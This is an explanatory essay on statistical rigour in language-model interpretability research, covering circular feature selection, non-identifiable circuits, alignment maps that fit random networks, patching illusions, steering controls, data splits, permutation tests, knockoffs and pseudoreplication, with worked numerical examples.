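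Non-identifiability also occurs outside invented examples. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues searched exhaustively through the possible explanations of small networks. They found many incompatible explanations, even in random networks, and many circuits remained after they required both faithfulness and minimality. Non-identifiability may also explain why EAP-IG circuits are unstable, but the instability doesn't prove it, since some of the variation could come from small samples or approximation errors.

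### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

In causal abstraction, researchers start from an algorithm rather than from components and test whether the network carries it out. For the sentence about Mary and John, the algorithm might use one internal variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, and then output the other name.

To test this, a researcher picks the part of the activations that supposedly holds the variable and replaces it with the same part from a sentence where the order is reversed. The model should now give the other name. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's output matches the algorithm's.

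The variable may not be encoded in any single neuron, so researchers train an alignment map to convert the activations into new coordinates. They swap some of those coordinates, then convert the result back into activations. The map is usually linear, in effect a rotation.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without that restriction, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves the task, under a few further assumptions. These are mainly that every layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that produces it. An unrestricted map can then do the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, by recovering the whole input from the activations, working out what the algorithm would answer, and choosing an activation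 that makes the network give the same answer.

The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one, using Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task. With a non-linear map, accuracy reached 100% at every model size, even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task at all. The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy throughout the model's training.

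With linear maps, the accuracy followed the model's own performance much more closely. That seems a good reason to prefer linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify the intuition formally. Even a linear map sometimes did better than the model, so it may have learned part of the task. A study with linear maps therefore rests on an assumption about how networks store information that the intervention alone doesn't test.

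The non-linear map failed on held-out sentences that shared no names with the training sentences. Ordinary held-out sentences, which did share names, had not revealed the problem.

### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Linear methods can also mislead. Makelov and colleagues showed this for patching along a single direction, where the researcher replaces only one part of a component's activation and leaves the rest alone. If v is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

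activation on B + (p_A − p_B) × v

where p_A and p_B measure how far the activations on prompts A and B extend along v.

A simple example is a component whose activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but it has no effect on anything later in the network. The second does affect the output, but it is 0 on both prompts. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. Replacing the component's whole activation on prompt B with its activation on prompt A changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0). This leaves the output unchanged, so the network doesn't use the component to distinguish the prompts.

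Now the researcher patches along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The activations extend 1/√2 along it on prompt A and −1/√2 on prompt B, a difference of √2. The patched activation is

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The patch changes the second number from 0 to 1, so the output changes. Neither prompt produces this signal, but the changed output makes it look as if the researcher has found the direction that carries the information.

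A researcher is unlikely to choose such a direction by accident, but an automatic search for the direction with the largest effect can find it. Makelov and colleagues found a real case in the indirect-object task, in an MLP layer (a part of the model that processes each token separately) that earlier work had found to contribute very little. They think the problem may be common in such layers, and argue that it can explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing weights in places where the model doesn't seem to store it.

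They do not reject the method. In the same task, they found another direction that passed further tests of its role, in the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer. The two-number example suggests that a researcher can check a result by patching the whole component, or by removing the part of the direction that does not affect later computation and patching again. If the effect disappears, the original result was probably an illusion.

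Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed the "interpretability illusion" arguments in a reply published in 2024. Atticus Geiger, who had helped develop the search method, was an author of both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, so the disagreement is probably more about what to call an illusion than about the algebra. Makelov and colleagues had considered a more favourable reading, in which the component contains two real signals that normally cancel out and the patch separates them. They thought this unlikely, because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would then have to contain such a pair.

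### Controls for steering

Researchers often test what a feature means by steering, usually by adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. If adding a supposed "honesty" feature makes the model admit more mistakes, this is evidence that the direction can affect honesty, but not yet that the effect is specific to that feature, because adding a large enough vector in almost any direction changes what a model writes.

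The simplest control is to put random directions of the same length through the same selection as the feature. Suppose random directions change the rate of admitted mistakes by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If a researcher tries 100 features and the best one changes the rate by 7 points, that is no more than chance would produce, because the best of 100 random directions would average about 7.5 points. Testing the chosen feature on new prompts would not solve this if the random directions also have repeatable effects on the model. The researcher would also need to measure the effect of the best of 100 random directions on those prompts.

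Random directions can also be too weak a control, because later layers may respond to a real feature's direction but hardly at all to a random one. A stricter control is to steer with other learned features from the same layer that are active about as often and as strongly but have unrelated descriptions. If steering with features for cooking or French grammar also makes the model admit more mistakes, honesty is a poor explanation for why a supposed honesty feature does so.

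Neither control rules out that the feature has a closely related meaning. A feature for apologies might increase admissions of error as much as a feature for honesty would, so the researcher should also steer with features for the most plausible alternative meanings and measure side effects. For example, a model hasn't become more honest if it admits more mistakes because it apologises even for correct answers.

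## How can a feature be selected and tested without circularity?

Kriegeskorte and colleagues ended their 2009 paper with a policy for avoiding circular analysis. Researchers have three legitimate options, in order of preference:

1. Test every candidate on all the data and correct for the number of tests. No candidate gets a second test, so the analysis can't be circular.
2. If the question calls for a closer look at a few candidates, show that the result is independent of the selection under the null hypothesis. The researcher can then use all the data for both.
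3. Otherwise, choose the candidates on one part of the data and test them on another.

They also recommend running the complete analysis on random numbers. If it finds an effect there, something is wrong, but finding nothing doesn't prove that the analysis is sound.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues argue that researchers who might accept circularity to detect weak effects can instead gain power by raising the significance threshold to 0.1 or 0.2. Readers then know how lenient the test was, whereas a circular analysis raises the false-positive rate by an unknown amount.

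### A procedure for one feature

The 2009 policy deals with same-data selection and many tests. A researcher looking for an anger feature among the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder also has to deal with weak baselines and rival explanations. These steps cover all four problems:

1. Write down the claim, the candidates, the score and the baselines before looking at any results. This helps with many tests, because nobody can correct for analyses that nobody counted.
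2. Put some prompts aside as test data, keeping prompts from the same template together. This prevents same-data selection.
3. Search the remaining prompts freely, then repeat the whole search with shuffled labels to see how well the best candidate would score by luck. This deals with many tests.
4. Fix the feature and its description, measure it once on the test data, and report the result whatever it is. This completes the protection against same-data selection and gives an unbiased effect size.
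5. Run the same search and the same test on a random network and on simple rivals, such as counting angry words. This addresses the wrong baseline.
6. Look for other features that do equally well, and try interventions on which the rival explanations should differ. This addresses non-identifiability, though it may not resolve it. If several explanations remain, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one.

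A researcher who only wants ideas for later work can stop after the search and present the results as ideas.

### What a split costs

Splitting the data reduces the chance of finding a real feature. Suppose the researcher has 500 angry and 500 calm messages. One feature has a true standardized difference of 0.3 between the two groups, and the other 16,383 are independent, normally distributed noise. The table compares three ways to use the messages, with one-sided tests and a familywise error rate of 5%.

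| Method | Chance of finding the real feature |
|---|---|
| Test every feature on all messages, with a Bonferroni correction | 59% |
| Choose the best feature on half the messages, test it on the other half | 26% |
| Choose the best 20 on half the messages, test those on the other half | 44% |

Testing every feature on all the data finds the real feature most often, but its measured difference averages 0.34 when it passes the threshold, because the threshold filters out low estimates. If the researcher splits the data into a search half and a test half, the estimate from the test half averages 0.3, provided the researcher reports it whether or not it is significant. Testing only the top feature from the search half is wasteful, because that feature is often noise.

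Kriegeskorte and colleagues think of the first half of the data as used up in making the hypothesis more specific. A test of one named feature needs less data than a test of whether any feature in the dictionary responds to anger.

### Which prompts count as separate data?

Data that share noise have to stay on the same side of the split. In fMRI, consecutive images share noise, so separating odd-numbered images from even-numbered ones would leave the two halves dependent. Kriegeskorte and colleagues advise splitting by whole scanning runs.

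Prompts can share a template, a source document or a set of names. In the experiments with non-linear alignment maps, testing on held-out sentences that reused names from the training sentences missed a failure that appeared with new names.

Splitting by template can greatly reduce statistical power. If the 50 messages of each kind come from five templates, and messages from one template are nearly interchangeable, the researcher might search with three templates per class and test with two. The standard error of the standardized difference would then be about 0.8 in the search and 1.0 in the test, so the researcher could detect only very large differences. Detecting smaller ones would require more templates, preferably written by different people.

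### Repeating the selection in every fold

Cross-validation uses scarce data more efficiently than a single split, but only if the researcher repeats the selection in every round. Nested cross-validation does this with one loop inside another. With 100 messages and 32 layers to choose from, it could work like this:

1. Divide the messages into five groups of 20 and set one group aside.
2. Divide the other 80 into four groups. For each layer, train a probe on three of the groups and test it on the fourth, until each group has served as the test once.
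3. Choose the layer with the best average accuracy, and train a new probe there on all 80 messages.
4. Test that probe on the 20 messages set aside.
5. Repeat with each of the five groups set aside, and average the five results.

If no layer carried any information about anger, the final average would be about 50%. Picking the best of 32 independent layers by ordinary cross-validation would give about 60%. The final average requires training 645 probes instead of 160, which adds little computation for linear probes but a lot if each round requires training a new SAE.

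Each round may choose a different layer or feature, so the final accuracy measures the search procedure rather than any one feature. If five rounds pick five different "anger features", the model may well carry information about anger, but the researcher has little reason to call any one of them the anger feature. The five results also come from overlapping training data, so treating them as independent would make their average look more certain than it is.

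### Shuffling labels through the whole search

A permutation test can account for an entire search. The researcher randomly reassigns the "angry" and "calm" labels, repeats every step from the choice of layer to the ranking of features, and records only the best score. After 999 shuffles, the researcher calculates the p-value with the same formula as in the test against random networks, using the best score from each shuffle in place of each random network's score. This controls the familywise error rate, as recording the largest cluster did in the permutation test for brain scans.

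Testing each feature separately would take far more computation. With a Bonferroni correction for 16,384 features, a p-value must be at most 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003. The smallest p-value that B shuffles can give is 1/(B + 1), so each feature would need at least 327,679 shuffles. That means computing 5.4 billion feature scores, compared with 16 million for the maximum-statistic method. A formula such as the t-test avoids the shuffles, but it is least reliable for very small p-values, especially with SAE features that are zero on most texts.

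The threshold based on the maximum score also falls when features are duplicated. With 50 messages per class and independent features, it would be a standardized difference of about 0.9, the same as Bonferroni's. If the features formed 1,024 groups of 16 identical ones, the best noise score would tend to be lower, and the threshold would fall to about 0.78, while Bonferroni's would stay at 0.9. A feature with a true difference of 1.0 would then pass the lower threshold about 85% of the time, compared with roughly 70% for Bonferroni's.

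Comparing a trained network with 20 random networks is enough for one test at the 0.05 level, but a Bonferroni correction for 32 layers raises the minimum to 639. If the researcher instead puts the layers' scores on a common scale and compares only the best score from each network, 20 random networks are enough again. But the trained network must then beat all 20, because a single random network that does as well raises the p-value to 2/21, or about 0.095.

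The researcher must also shuffle labels by template, so that all messages from one template get the same label. With five templates per class, there are only 252 ways to label five of the ten templates "angry", so the smallest possible p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004, however many messages there are.

### When the groups come from the data

Splitting the data fails when the researcher derives the groups from the same measurements that the test uses. In single-cell biology, where this problem is well known, biologists count the RNA molecules from each gene in thousands of cells, cluster the cells by these counts, and then test which genes differ between the clusters. Clustering has already separated cells with different counts, so an ordinary test will find differences even if all the cells are of one type.

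Suppose 200 identical cells have normally distributed measurements of one gene, and a clustering algorithm splits them at the median. The two clusters' means will differ by about 1.6 standard deviations, or almost 19 standard errors. Holding out half the cells doesn't help, because the biologist must assign each held-out cell to a cluster before testing. If that assignment depends on the same gene, the difference will again be about 1.6 standard deviations.

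Data thinning splits each measurement instead of the set of cells. If a cell has eight molecules from a gene, the biologist tosses a coin for each one and might get five heads and three tails. The heads go into a dataset for clustering, the tails into one for testing, and every cell is in both. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution (the usual model for independent random events), the two numbers are statistically independent. In general,

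covariance of the two halves = ¼ × (variance of the count − mean of the count)

The two halves of a thinned count are uncorrelated if the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If the count has a mean of 10 but a variance of 20, for reasons unrelated to cell type, the halves have a correlation of 1/3 and the test is circular again. Thinning also leaves each half with fewer molecules, so rare cell types are harder to find.

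Selective inference uses all the data for both selection and testing, and corrects the p-value for the selection. The researcher calculates how often noise alone would produce a result at least this extreme among the datasets that would have led to the same selection. For example, a researcher might select a voxel because its estimate exceeds 3.09 standard errors. If the estimate is 3.5, the ordinary one-sided p-value is 0.00023. But only 0.1% of noise estimates exceed 3.09, so the corrected p-value is 0.00023/0.001, or 0.23. The estimate would have to reach about 3.9 for a corrected p-value of 0.05.

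A selective test can lose a lot of power when the top two candidates have similar scores. Suppose the best of 16,384 independent features scores 5.0 standard errors and the runner-up 4.9. After a Bonferroni correction, the winner has a p-value of about 0.005. A selective test instead conditions on the winner scoring above 4.9. Noise that exceeds 4.9 also exceeds 5.0 about 60% of the time, so the selective p-value is about 0.60, which makes the test a bad choice here even though it is valid.

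In 2009 Kriegeskorte and colleagues wrote that methods for modelling the effect of selection had yet to be developed. Statisticians have since developed them for several common procedures, including two popular clustering methods. The calculations usually assume normally distributed noise and need a separate derivation for each selection algorithm. Some of this work applies to neural networks. *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (2023) gives p-values for the parts of an input that a network marks as important, and *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025) does the same for networks that process graphs. *si4onnx* (2025) is a Python package for such tests, and *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference* (2026) covers a broader class of selection algorithms.

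The clustering problem can arise in interpretability when a researcher clusters unlabelled prompts by their activations and then lists the features that differ between the clusters. Thinning is hard to apply here because an activation is an exact number, not a count of molecules that can be divided. It is often easier to check the clusters against something outside the activations, such as people's judgements of the prompts.

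### Knockoffs

Knockoffs control the false discovery rate without a data split. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. It has the same statistical relationships with the other features as the original, but the researcher generates it without looking at the labels. The researcher then fits one model to the originals and the knockoffs together, and computes for each feature

W = size of the original's weight − size of the knockoff's weight

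If a feature adds nothing to what the others reveal about the label, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. For a false discovery rate q, the researcher finds the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and reports the features with W of at least t. Because of the 1 in the numerator, a search at q = 0.1 reports at least ten features or none, so the method can't confirm a single feature.

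*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to SAE features from a language model with 70 million parameters, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The SAE had 32,768 features, too many for a stable estimate of their correlations, so Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. This step didn't use the sentiment labels, so it can't favour features that match them by luck, but it drops rare features that might matter. At a false discovery rate of 10%, knockoffs selected 129 of the 512.

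The guarantee depends on knowing how the features are distributed. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs as if the features were normally distributed. But one of his top ten features is active on only 5% of the sentences, and a normal distribution is a poor fit for a feature that is usually zero. Knockoffs are also generated randomly, and he reports only one draw, so it isn't clear how much the list would change with another draw.

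Some of the supporting evidence is circular. Enkhbayar selected features by their W values, then reports a standardized difference of 1.79 between the W values of the selected and rejected features as a sign that the two groups are clearly distinguishable. Sorting normally distributed noise and separating the top quarter from the rest would give a difference of about 2.7. He also reports 77.4% accuracy for a classifier, measured on its training data. The better evidence is that strongly positive W values greatly outnumber strongly negative ones, which noise wouldn't produce.

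He also treats the 383 rejected features as noise or spurious correlations, but a feature can be rejected because its signal is weak or because another feature carries the same information. "Real" here means related to the sentiment of the text. Since random networks matched BERT at predicting sentiment, showing that training produced these features would require a random-network control.

Testing which inputs a network uses requires a different null hypothesis. In *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, an early attempt to treat explanation as multiple hypothesis testing, Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020) point out that a network's output is an exact function of its inputs. Nearly any change to an input changes the output slightly, so the hypothesis that an input has no effect is always false, and testing it is useless. They instead test whether the output is surprisingly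 high compared with the outputs the network gives when part of the input is replaced with plausible alternatives.

One test replaces a part of the input many times and computes a p-value from how often the output is at least as high as the original output. It repeats this for every part and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the p-values. A faster version makes one replacement per part and uses the knockoff threshold, but its guarantee requires the parts to be independent, which regions of a photograph are not.

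Their example is a photograph of two impalas. LIME, a popular explanation method, marked the left one as important. Replacing it with plausible background lowered the network's probability for "impala" from 0.904 to 0.898. Replacing the right one, which the researchers' own test had selected, lowered the probability to 0.307.

### A comparison of SAE probes with ordinary probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a mostly noncircular comparison to test whether SAE features make better probes than raw activations do. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on a front page, and recorded Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text.

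For the SAE probes, they used only the training texts to rank features by the absolute difference in average activation between the two classes. They then trained a logistic regression on the top 16 or 128 features. The baselines were five standard methods on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. For each method, they tried ten settings and kept the one that did best on validation data.

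They then compared two hypothetical practitioners, one with only the baseline methods and one who also has SAE probes. Each tries every available method on a task, picks the best on validation data, and uses it on test data. The score was the AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. If they had picked the best of many SAE probes by its test score, SAEs could have appeared to win through luck.

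With up to 1,024 training texts per task, the second practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average. SAE probes gave no average improvement when training data were scarce or one class was rare. When some training labels were wrong, the validation labels contained errors too, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe again did no better.

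The choice of baseline had a large effect. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that such probes beat baselines that saw only the last token on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2% when the SAE probes also saw only the last token. The figure fell to 8.7% when they gave the baselines a good way to use the whole text too.

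The researchers disclose two departures from their own rules. They used test results to choose the SAEs and the number of features to keep. This should have helped the SAE probes, so it doesn't explain why they did worse than the baselines. They also ran the comparison at layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage. They got a similar result on a Llama model, again at the layer where its baselines did best. The findings are about usefulness for classification, and a feature that classifies poorly can still play a part in the model's computation.

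Some features that passed the held-out test failed on different texts. One feature identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. Another distinguished human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82, although it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. The held-out texts came from the same collection and had the same difference in endings, so the researchers found the problem only by looking at what the feature was active on.

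## Where does the comparison with neuroimaging break down?

The comparison is weakest when it comes to collecting new data. An fMRI researcher who doubts a result has to recruit and scan more people, while an interpretability researcher can often generate new prompts and repeat the whole study the same day. That makes errors from small samples much easier to avoid, but it doesn't help with errors that recur in every new set of prompts.

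### A replication in minutes

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, looked for SAE features that distinguish the prompts GPT-2 small gets wrong from those it gets right. They generated 300 prompts for the indirect-object task, in which one person gives another an object, using four templates and eight possible objects. GPT-2 small failed on 61 of them. Of 24,576 features, 146 differed significantly between failures and successes after a strict correction for the number of tests. The top feature had a standardized difference of 2.93 and an automatically generated label about cryptographic keys.

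One of the eight objects was "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts that contained it, but on only 19 of the other 255. The researchers first thought the feature was interfering with the task. But when they removed the feature from the activations, accuracy on the "keys" prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, so it was probably just responding to the word.

They also ran the study on five randomly generated sets of prompts, which took under ten minutes on a laptop. GPT-2 failed on at least 75% of the "keys" prompts in every set, but the original top feature ranked first in only one. The ten best features had nearly equal scores, so a slightly different sample could easily reorder them.

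The reruns showed that the ranking was unstable. They could not show how much of the result depended on a single word, because every set used the same eight objects. The researchers found that out by removing the "keys" prompts, which left only five significant features. (Part of the drop is lost statistical power, since only 19 failures remained.)

Prompts are easy to add, so researchers can also keep testing until something is significant. If there is no effect and a researcher checks the result after each of five equal batches, stopping at the first p < 0.05, the chance of a false positive is about 14%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) offers uncertainty estimates that stay valid however often the researcher checks the result.

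### Uncertainty without scanner noise

A model's activations on a given prompt are exact, so the uncertainty in an interpretability study comes from other sources.

| Source of uncertainty | Brain imaging | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Noise that differs from scan to scan | None for a given prompt |
| Materials | Which stimuli the researcher chose | Which prompts the researcher wrote or generated |
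| Individuals | Which people took part | Which training run produced the model |
| Analysis | Preprocessing, statistical model, threshold | Type of ablation, altered prompts, score, threshold |

Adding prompts reduces only the uncertainty about materials, and only if the new prompts differ in the ways that matter. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) similarly distinguishes between the variation in test scores that comes from running a model again, from drawing new questions and from rewording the prompt.

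### When almost everything is significant

Small samples often hide real effects in brain research. Interpretability can have the opposite problem, because a very large sample makes even trivial effects statistically significant. With n prompts in each class, the standard error of a standardized difference is √(2/n), so researchers can shrink it as far as their compute allows by adding prompts. The true difference is almost never exactly zero. Angry and calm messages, for example, differ in length, punctuation and vocabulary, and most features will respond slightly to at least one of these.

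Suppose the true standardized differences of 16,384 features are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. Only about one feature would have a true difference of 0.2 or more, which psychologists conventionally call a small effect. The table shows how many of the 16,384 features would be significant after a Bonferroni correction.

| Prompts per class | Smallest difference that passes | Features that pass, on average |
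|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.1 |
| 500 | 0.30 | 4 |
| 5,000 | 0.093 | 1,400 |
| 50,000 | 0.030 | 9,100 |
| 500,000 | 0.009 | 14,000 |

Nearly all of the 14,000 differences in the last row are real, so a stricter correction wouldn't be the right response. The researcher needs to ask how large each difference is and what to compare it with. One option is to test whether the difference exceeds a minimum set in advance, such as 0.5, rather than zero. A baseline is still necessary, because even a large difference may only reflect something like message length.

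A description can also pass a statistical test when it is only slightly more accurate than guessing, if the test uses enough texts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced the signals that make an attention head attend to a particular token, and had a language model describe each signal. They then had a language model judge whether the description fit different texts. They called a signal interpretable if the model accepted its description more often on texts that activate the signal strongly than on random texts, at a false discovery rate of 5%. In GPT-2 small, 63% of signals passed, with a median accuracy of 0.70, where guessing would give about 0.5. With 10,000 texts of each kind, a description could easily pass if the model accepted it on 52% of the strongly activating texts and 48% of the random ones. Franco and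 colleagues acknowledge that their criterion separates signal from noise but does not fully measure how good a description is.

### A thousand prompts from five templates

The calculations above assume that the prompts are independent. If they aren't, treating each prompt as an independent sample is pseudoreplication, which means confusing the number of data points with the number of independent samples (Lazic, 2010, *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*).

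In an example from Lazic, a researcher measures two rats ten times each to test whether they come from a population with a mean of 50. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a p-value of 0.00000027. Averaging each rat's ten measurements and testing the two averages gives 0.287. The rats did come from a population with a mean of 50, so the first p-value is misleading. More measurements of the same two rats would make it even smaller without adding information about other rats. Lazic found this mistake in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

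Prompts from one template are like measurements of one rat. Suppose a researcher steers a model with a feature and measures the change in the probability of an apology. There are 1,000 prompts, made by putting 200 names into each of five templates. The true effect varies between templates with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and between prompts from the same template with a standard deviation of 4. The standard error of the average effect is

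√(2²/5 + 4²/1,000) ≈ 0.90

If the researcher treats the prompts as independent, it appears to be

√((2² + 4²)/1,000) ≈ 0.14

An average effect of 1 point would then appear to be seven standard errors from zero, when it is really about one. A million prompts from the same five templates would reduce the standard error only to 0.89. Fifty templates with 20 names each, which is still 1,000 prompts, would reduce it to 0.31.

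The right calculation depends on the unit of inference, which is the kind of thing the researcher wants to draw a conclusion about. If the claim covers only these five templates, which is rarely what people want to know about, the differences between templates aren't a source of error, and the standard error is only 0.13.

It is hard to know in advance which differences between prompts matter. Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the indirect-object task, using two orders for the names and 15 wordings. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the names, so a thousand prompts with varied wording but one name order would miss the main division. In Pythia-160M, the circuits fell into many smaller groups according to the wording. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5,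 the two name orders shared a group and passive sentences formed their own. *State of What Art?* (2024) found that rephrasing the instructions can also drastically change a model's score and its ranking against other models.

Pseudoreplication is easy to overlook even in a careful study. Franco and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 64% for the share of interpretable signals in GPT-2. The interval would be about that wide if all 13,406 signals were independent, but they came from 100 prompts for a single task, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

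### One trained model

A study of one trained network has a sample size of one for claims about networks in general, however many prompts it uses. Training again from different random starting weights might produce a network that does the task differently. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) argues that researchers can safely generalise to the model they tested, under similar settings. One model is also enough to show that a behaviour is possible. But comparing several models adds less evidence than the number of models suggests, because models are not independent of each other. The five sizes of Pythia, for example, all learned from the same collection of text.

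Whether a finding generalizes beyond the sample matters less for a language model than it would in a brain study. Researchers rarely care about only the 20 people they scanned, but one language model can have millions of users, so a finding about that model alone may be useful.

### Where interpretability has it harder

Interpretability studies often test more candidates than neuroimaging studies, but for single features the extra candidates require only moderately more data. The best of 100,000 independent noise scores averages about 4.4 standard errors, and the best of 16 million, the size of the GPT-4 dictionary, averages about 5.4. Collecting 50% more prompts shrinks the standard error enough to offset this difference.

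Multiple testing is a much worse problem for circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, so a Bonferroni correction for all 2³²⁴⁹¹ possible subsets of edges would be useless. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) suggests that statisticians develop multiple-testing methods for validating circuits.

Analysis choices may be a bigger problem than the number of candidates. *Explanation Multiplicity* varied seven such choices on GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task, including the type of ablation, the score for judging circuits and the sample of prompts. Every option came from published software or research, and the plan was public before the main analysis began. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and the layers it mainly used.

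Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of the combinations, credited early layers, and the next most common, from 28%, credited late layers. Using the same score throughout reduced the disagreement to 59%. Using the same random sample of prompts reduced it by only 0.1 percentage points, so collecting more prompts of the same kind would hardly have helped.

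Real researchers don't pick their settings at random, so the 73% is not the chance that two of them would disagree. Some of the disagreement was only about circuit size. Among circuits with the same number of edges, statements about layers alone differed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. The discovered circuits therefore contain some information, but their main layers still depend on the settings. The study covers one small model and one task.

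Even testing a finished circuit involves choices like these. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of testing a circuit. One keeps only the edges the search selected, and the other keeps every outgoing edge of the components where those edges start. Measured accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher with the second.

Researchers also often describe a feature after seeing its strongest examples. The description can be almost anything, so nobody can count the alternatives and correct for them. An fMRI researcher who compares faces with houses has at least fixed the comparison before the scan. Brain researchers can over-interpret results too, for instance by inferring a mental process from an active region, although one region can take part in many processes. In the "keys" study, the label about cryptography suggested a simple explanation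 involving interference, but the ablation didn't support it.

### How much should researchers have to test?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues for stricter statistical standards and answers several objections to them.

The paper exempts exploratory work from statistical tests if its purpose is to generate hypotheses. A strict threshold would throw away weak leads that later studies might confirm. But the exemption ends once someone presents a lead as a finding, and the burden of collecting new data is a poor excuse for skipping the follow-up. In the "keys" study, the ablation and the comparison with raw activations each took under ten minutes. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that researchers should start running controls when they find a striking difference in one feature.

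Others expect better methods to remove the failures, and better methods do sometimes remove errors. Franco and colleagues changed how an earlier tracing method measures a signal's effect on attention, and the average circuit for the indirect-object task in Gemma-2 2B shrank from 688 components to 87. They show that the heads' attention doesn't depend on many of the discarded components. Using more prompts would not have stopped the earlier method from including them. But a researcher still needs a fair comparison to show that a new method is better. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that many past improvements, such as random baselines and limits on how much a probe can memorise, were themselves statistical remedies.

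A more practical view is that an explanation is good enough if it is useful for a task. In the "keys" study, for example, a classifier using the top 100 SAE features predicted GPT-2's failures with an AUC of 0.927, but one using the raw activations reached 0.929, so the features added no predictive power. Both classifiers were probably detecting mostly the word "keys", which would help little on text where that word is rare. The 0.927 also appears to be circular, because the researchers describe a fixed set of top features, apparently ranked on all 300 prompts before cross-validation. The effect was probably small, since a classifier using all 24,576 features, with no selection, reached 0.933. Judging an explanation by its usefulness avoids the question of whether it is true, but the researcher still needs a baseline and suitable test data.

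*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that the deeper problem is non-identifiability, which it distinguishes from estimation error, poorly fitting explanations, and claims about something other than what the researcher measured. Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and good baselines can deal with many claims that don't match the measurement, but neither removes non-identifiability. This matters most to researchers who believe that a network carries out one true algorithm, because they need evidence that singles it out.

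The argument is sound for circuits with redundant pathways. But the paper's own distinctions don't fit well with its further claim that non-identifiability is the common root of the field's failures. A sentiment probe that works on a random network needs a better baseline, and the "keys" feature needed prompts with more varied objects.

Different circuits can also be compatible explanations. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, varying how common the copied tokens were. The circuits differed even when the researchers repeated the search under the same conditions. But edges found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most conditions were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers concluded that the search was selecting from many interchangeable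 versions of one mechanism. They confirmed that their method could detect separate mechanisms by testing it on small models trained to follow two different rules.

*Explanation Multiplicity* found the opposite. Its circuits agreed in function hardly more than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly changed the input and kept the search method the same, while *Explanation Multiplicity* changed the method. Testing circuits from many methods on the same range of inputs would help show whether they are versions of one mechanism or incompatible explanations.
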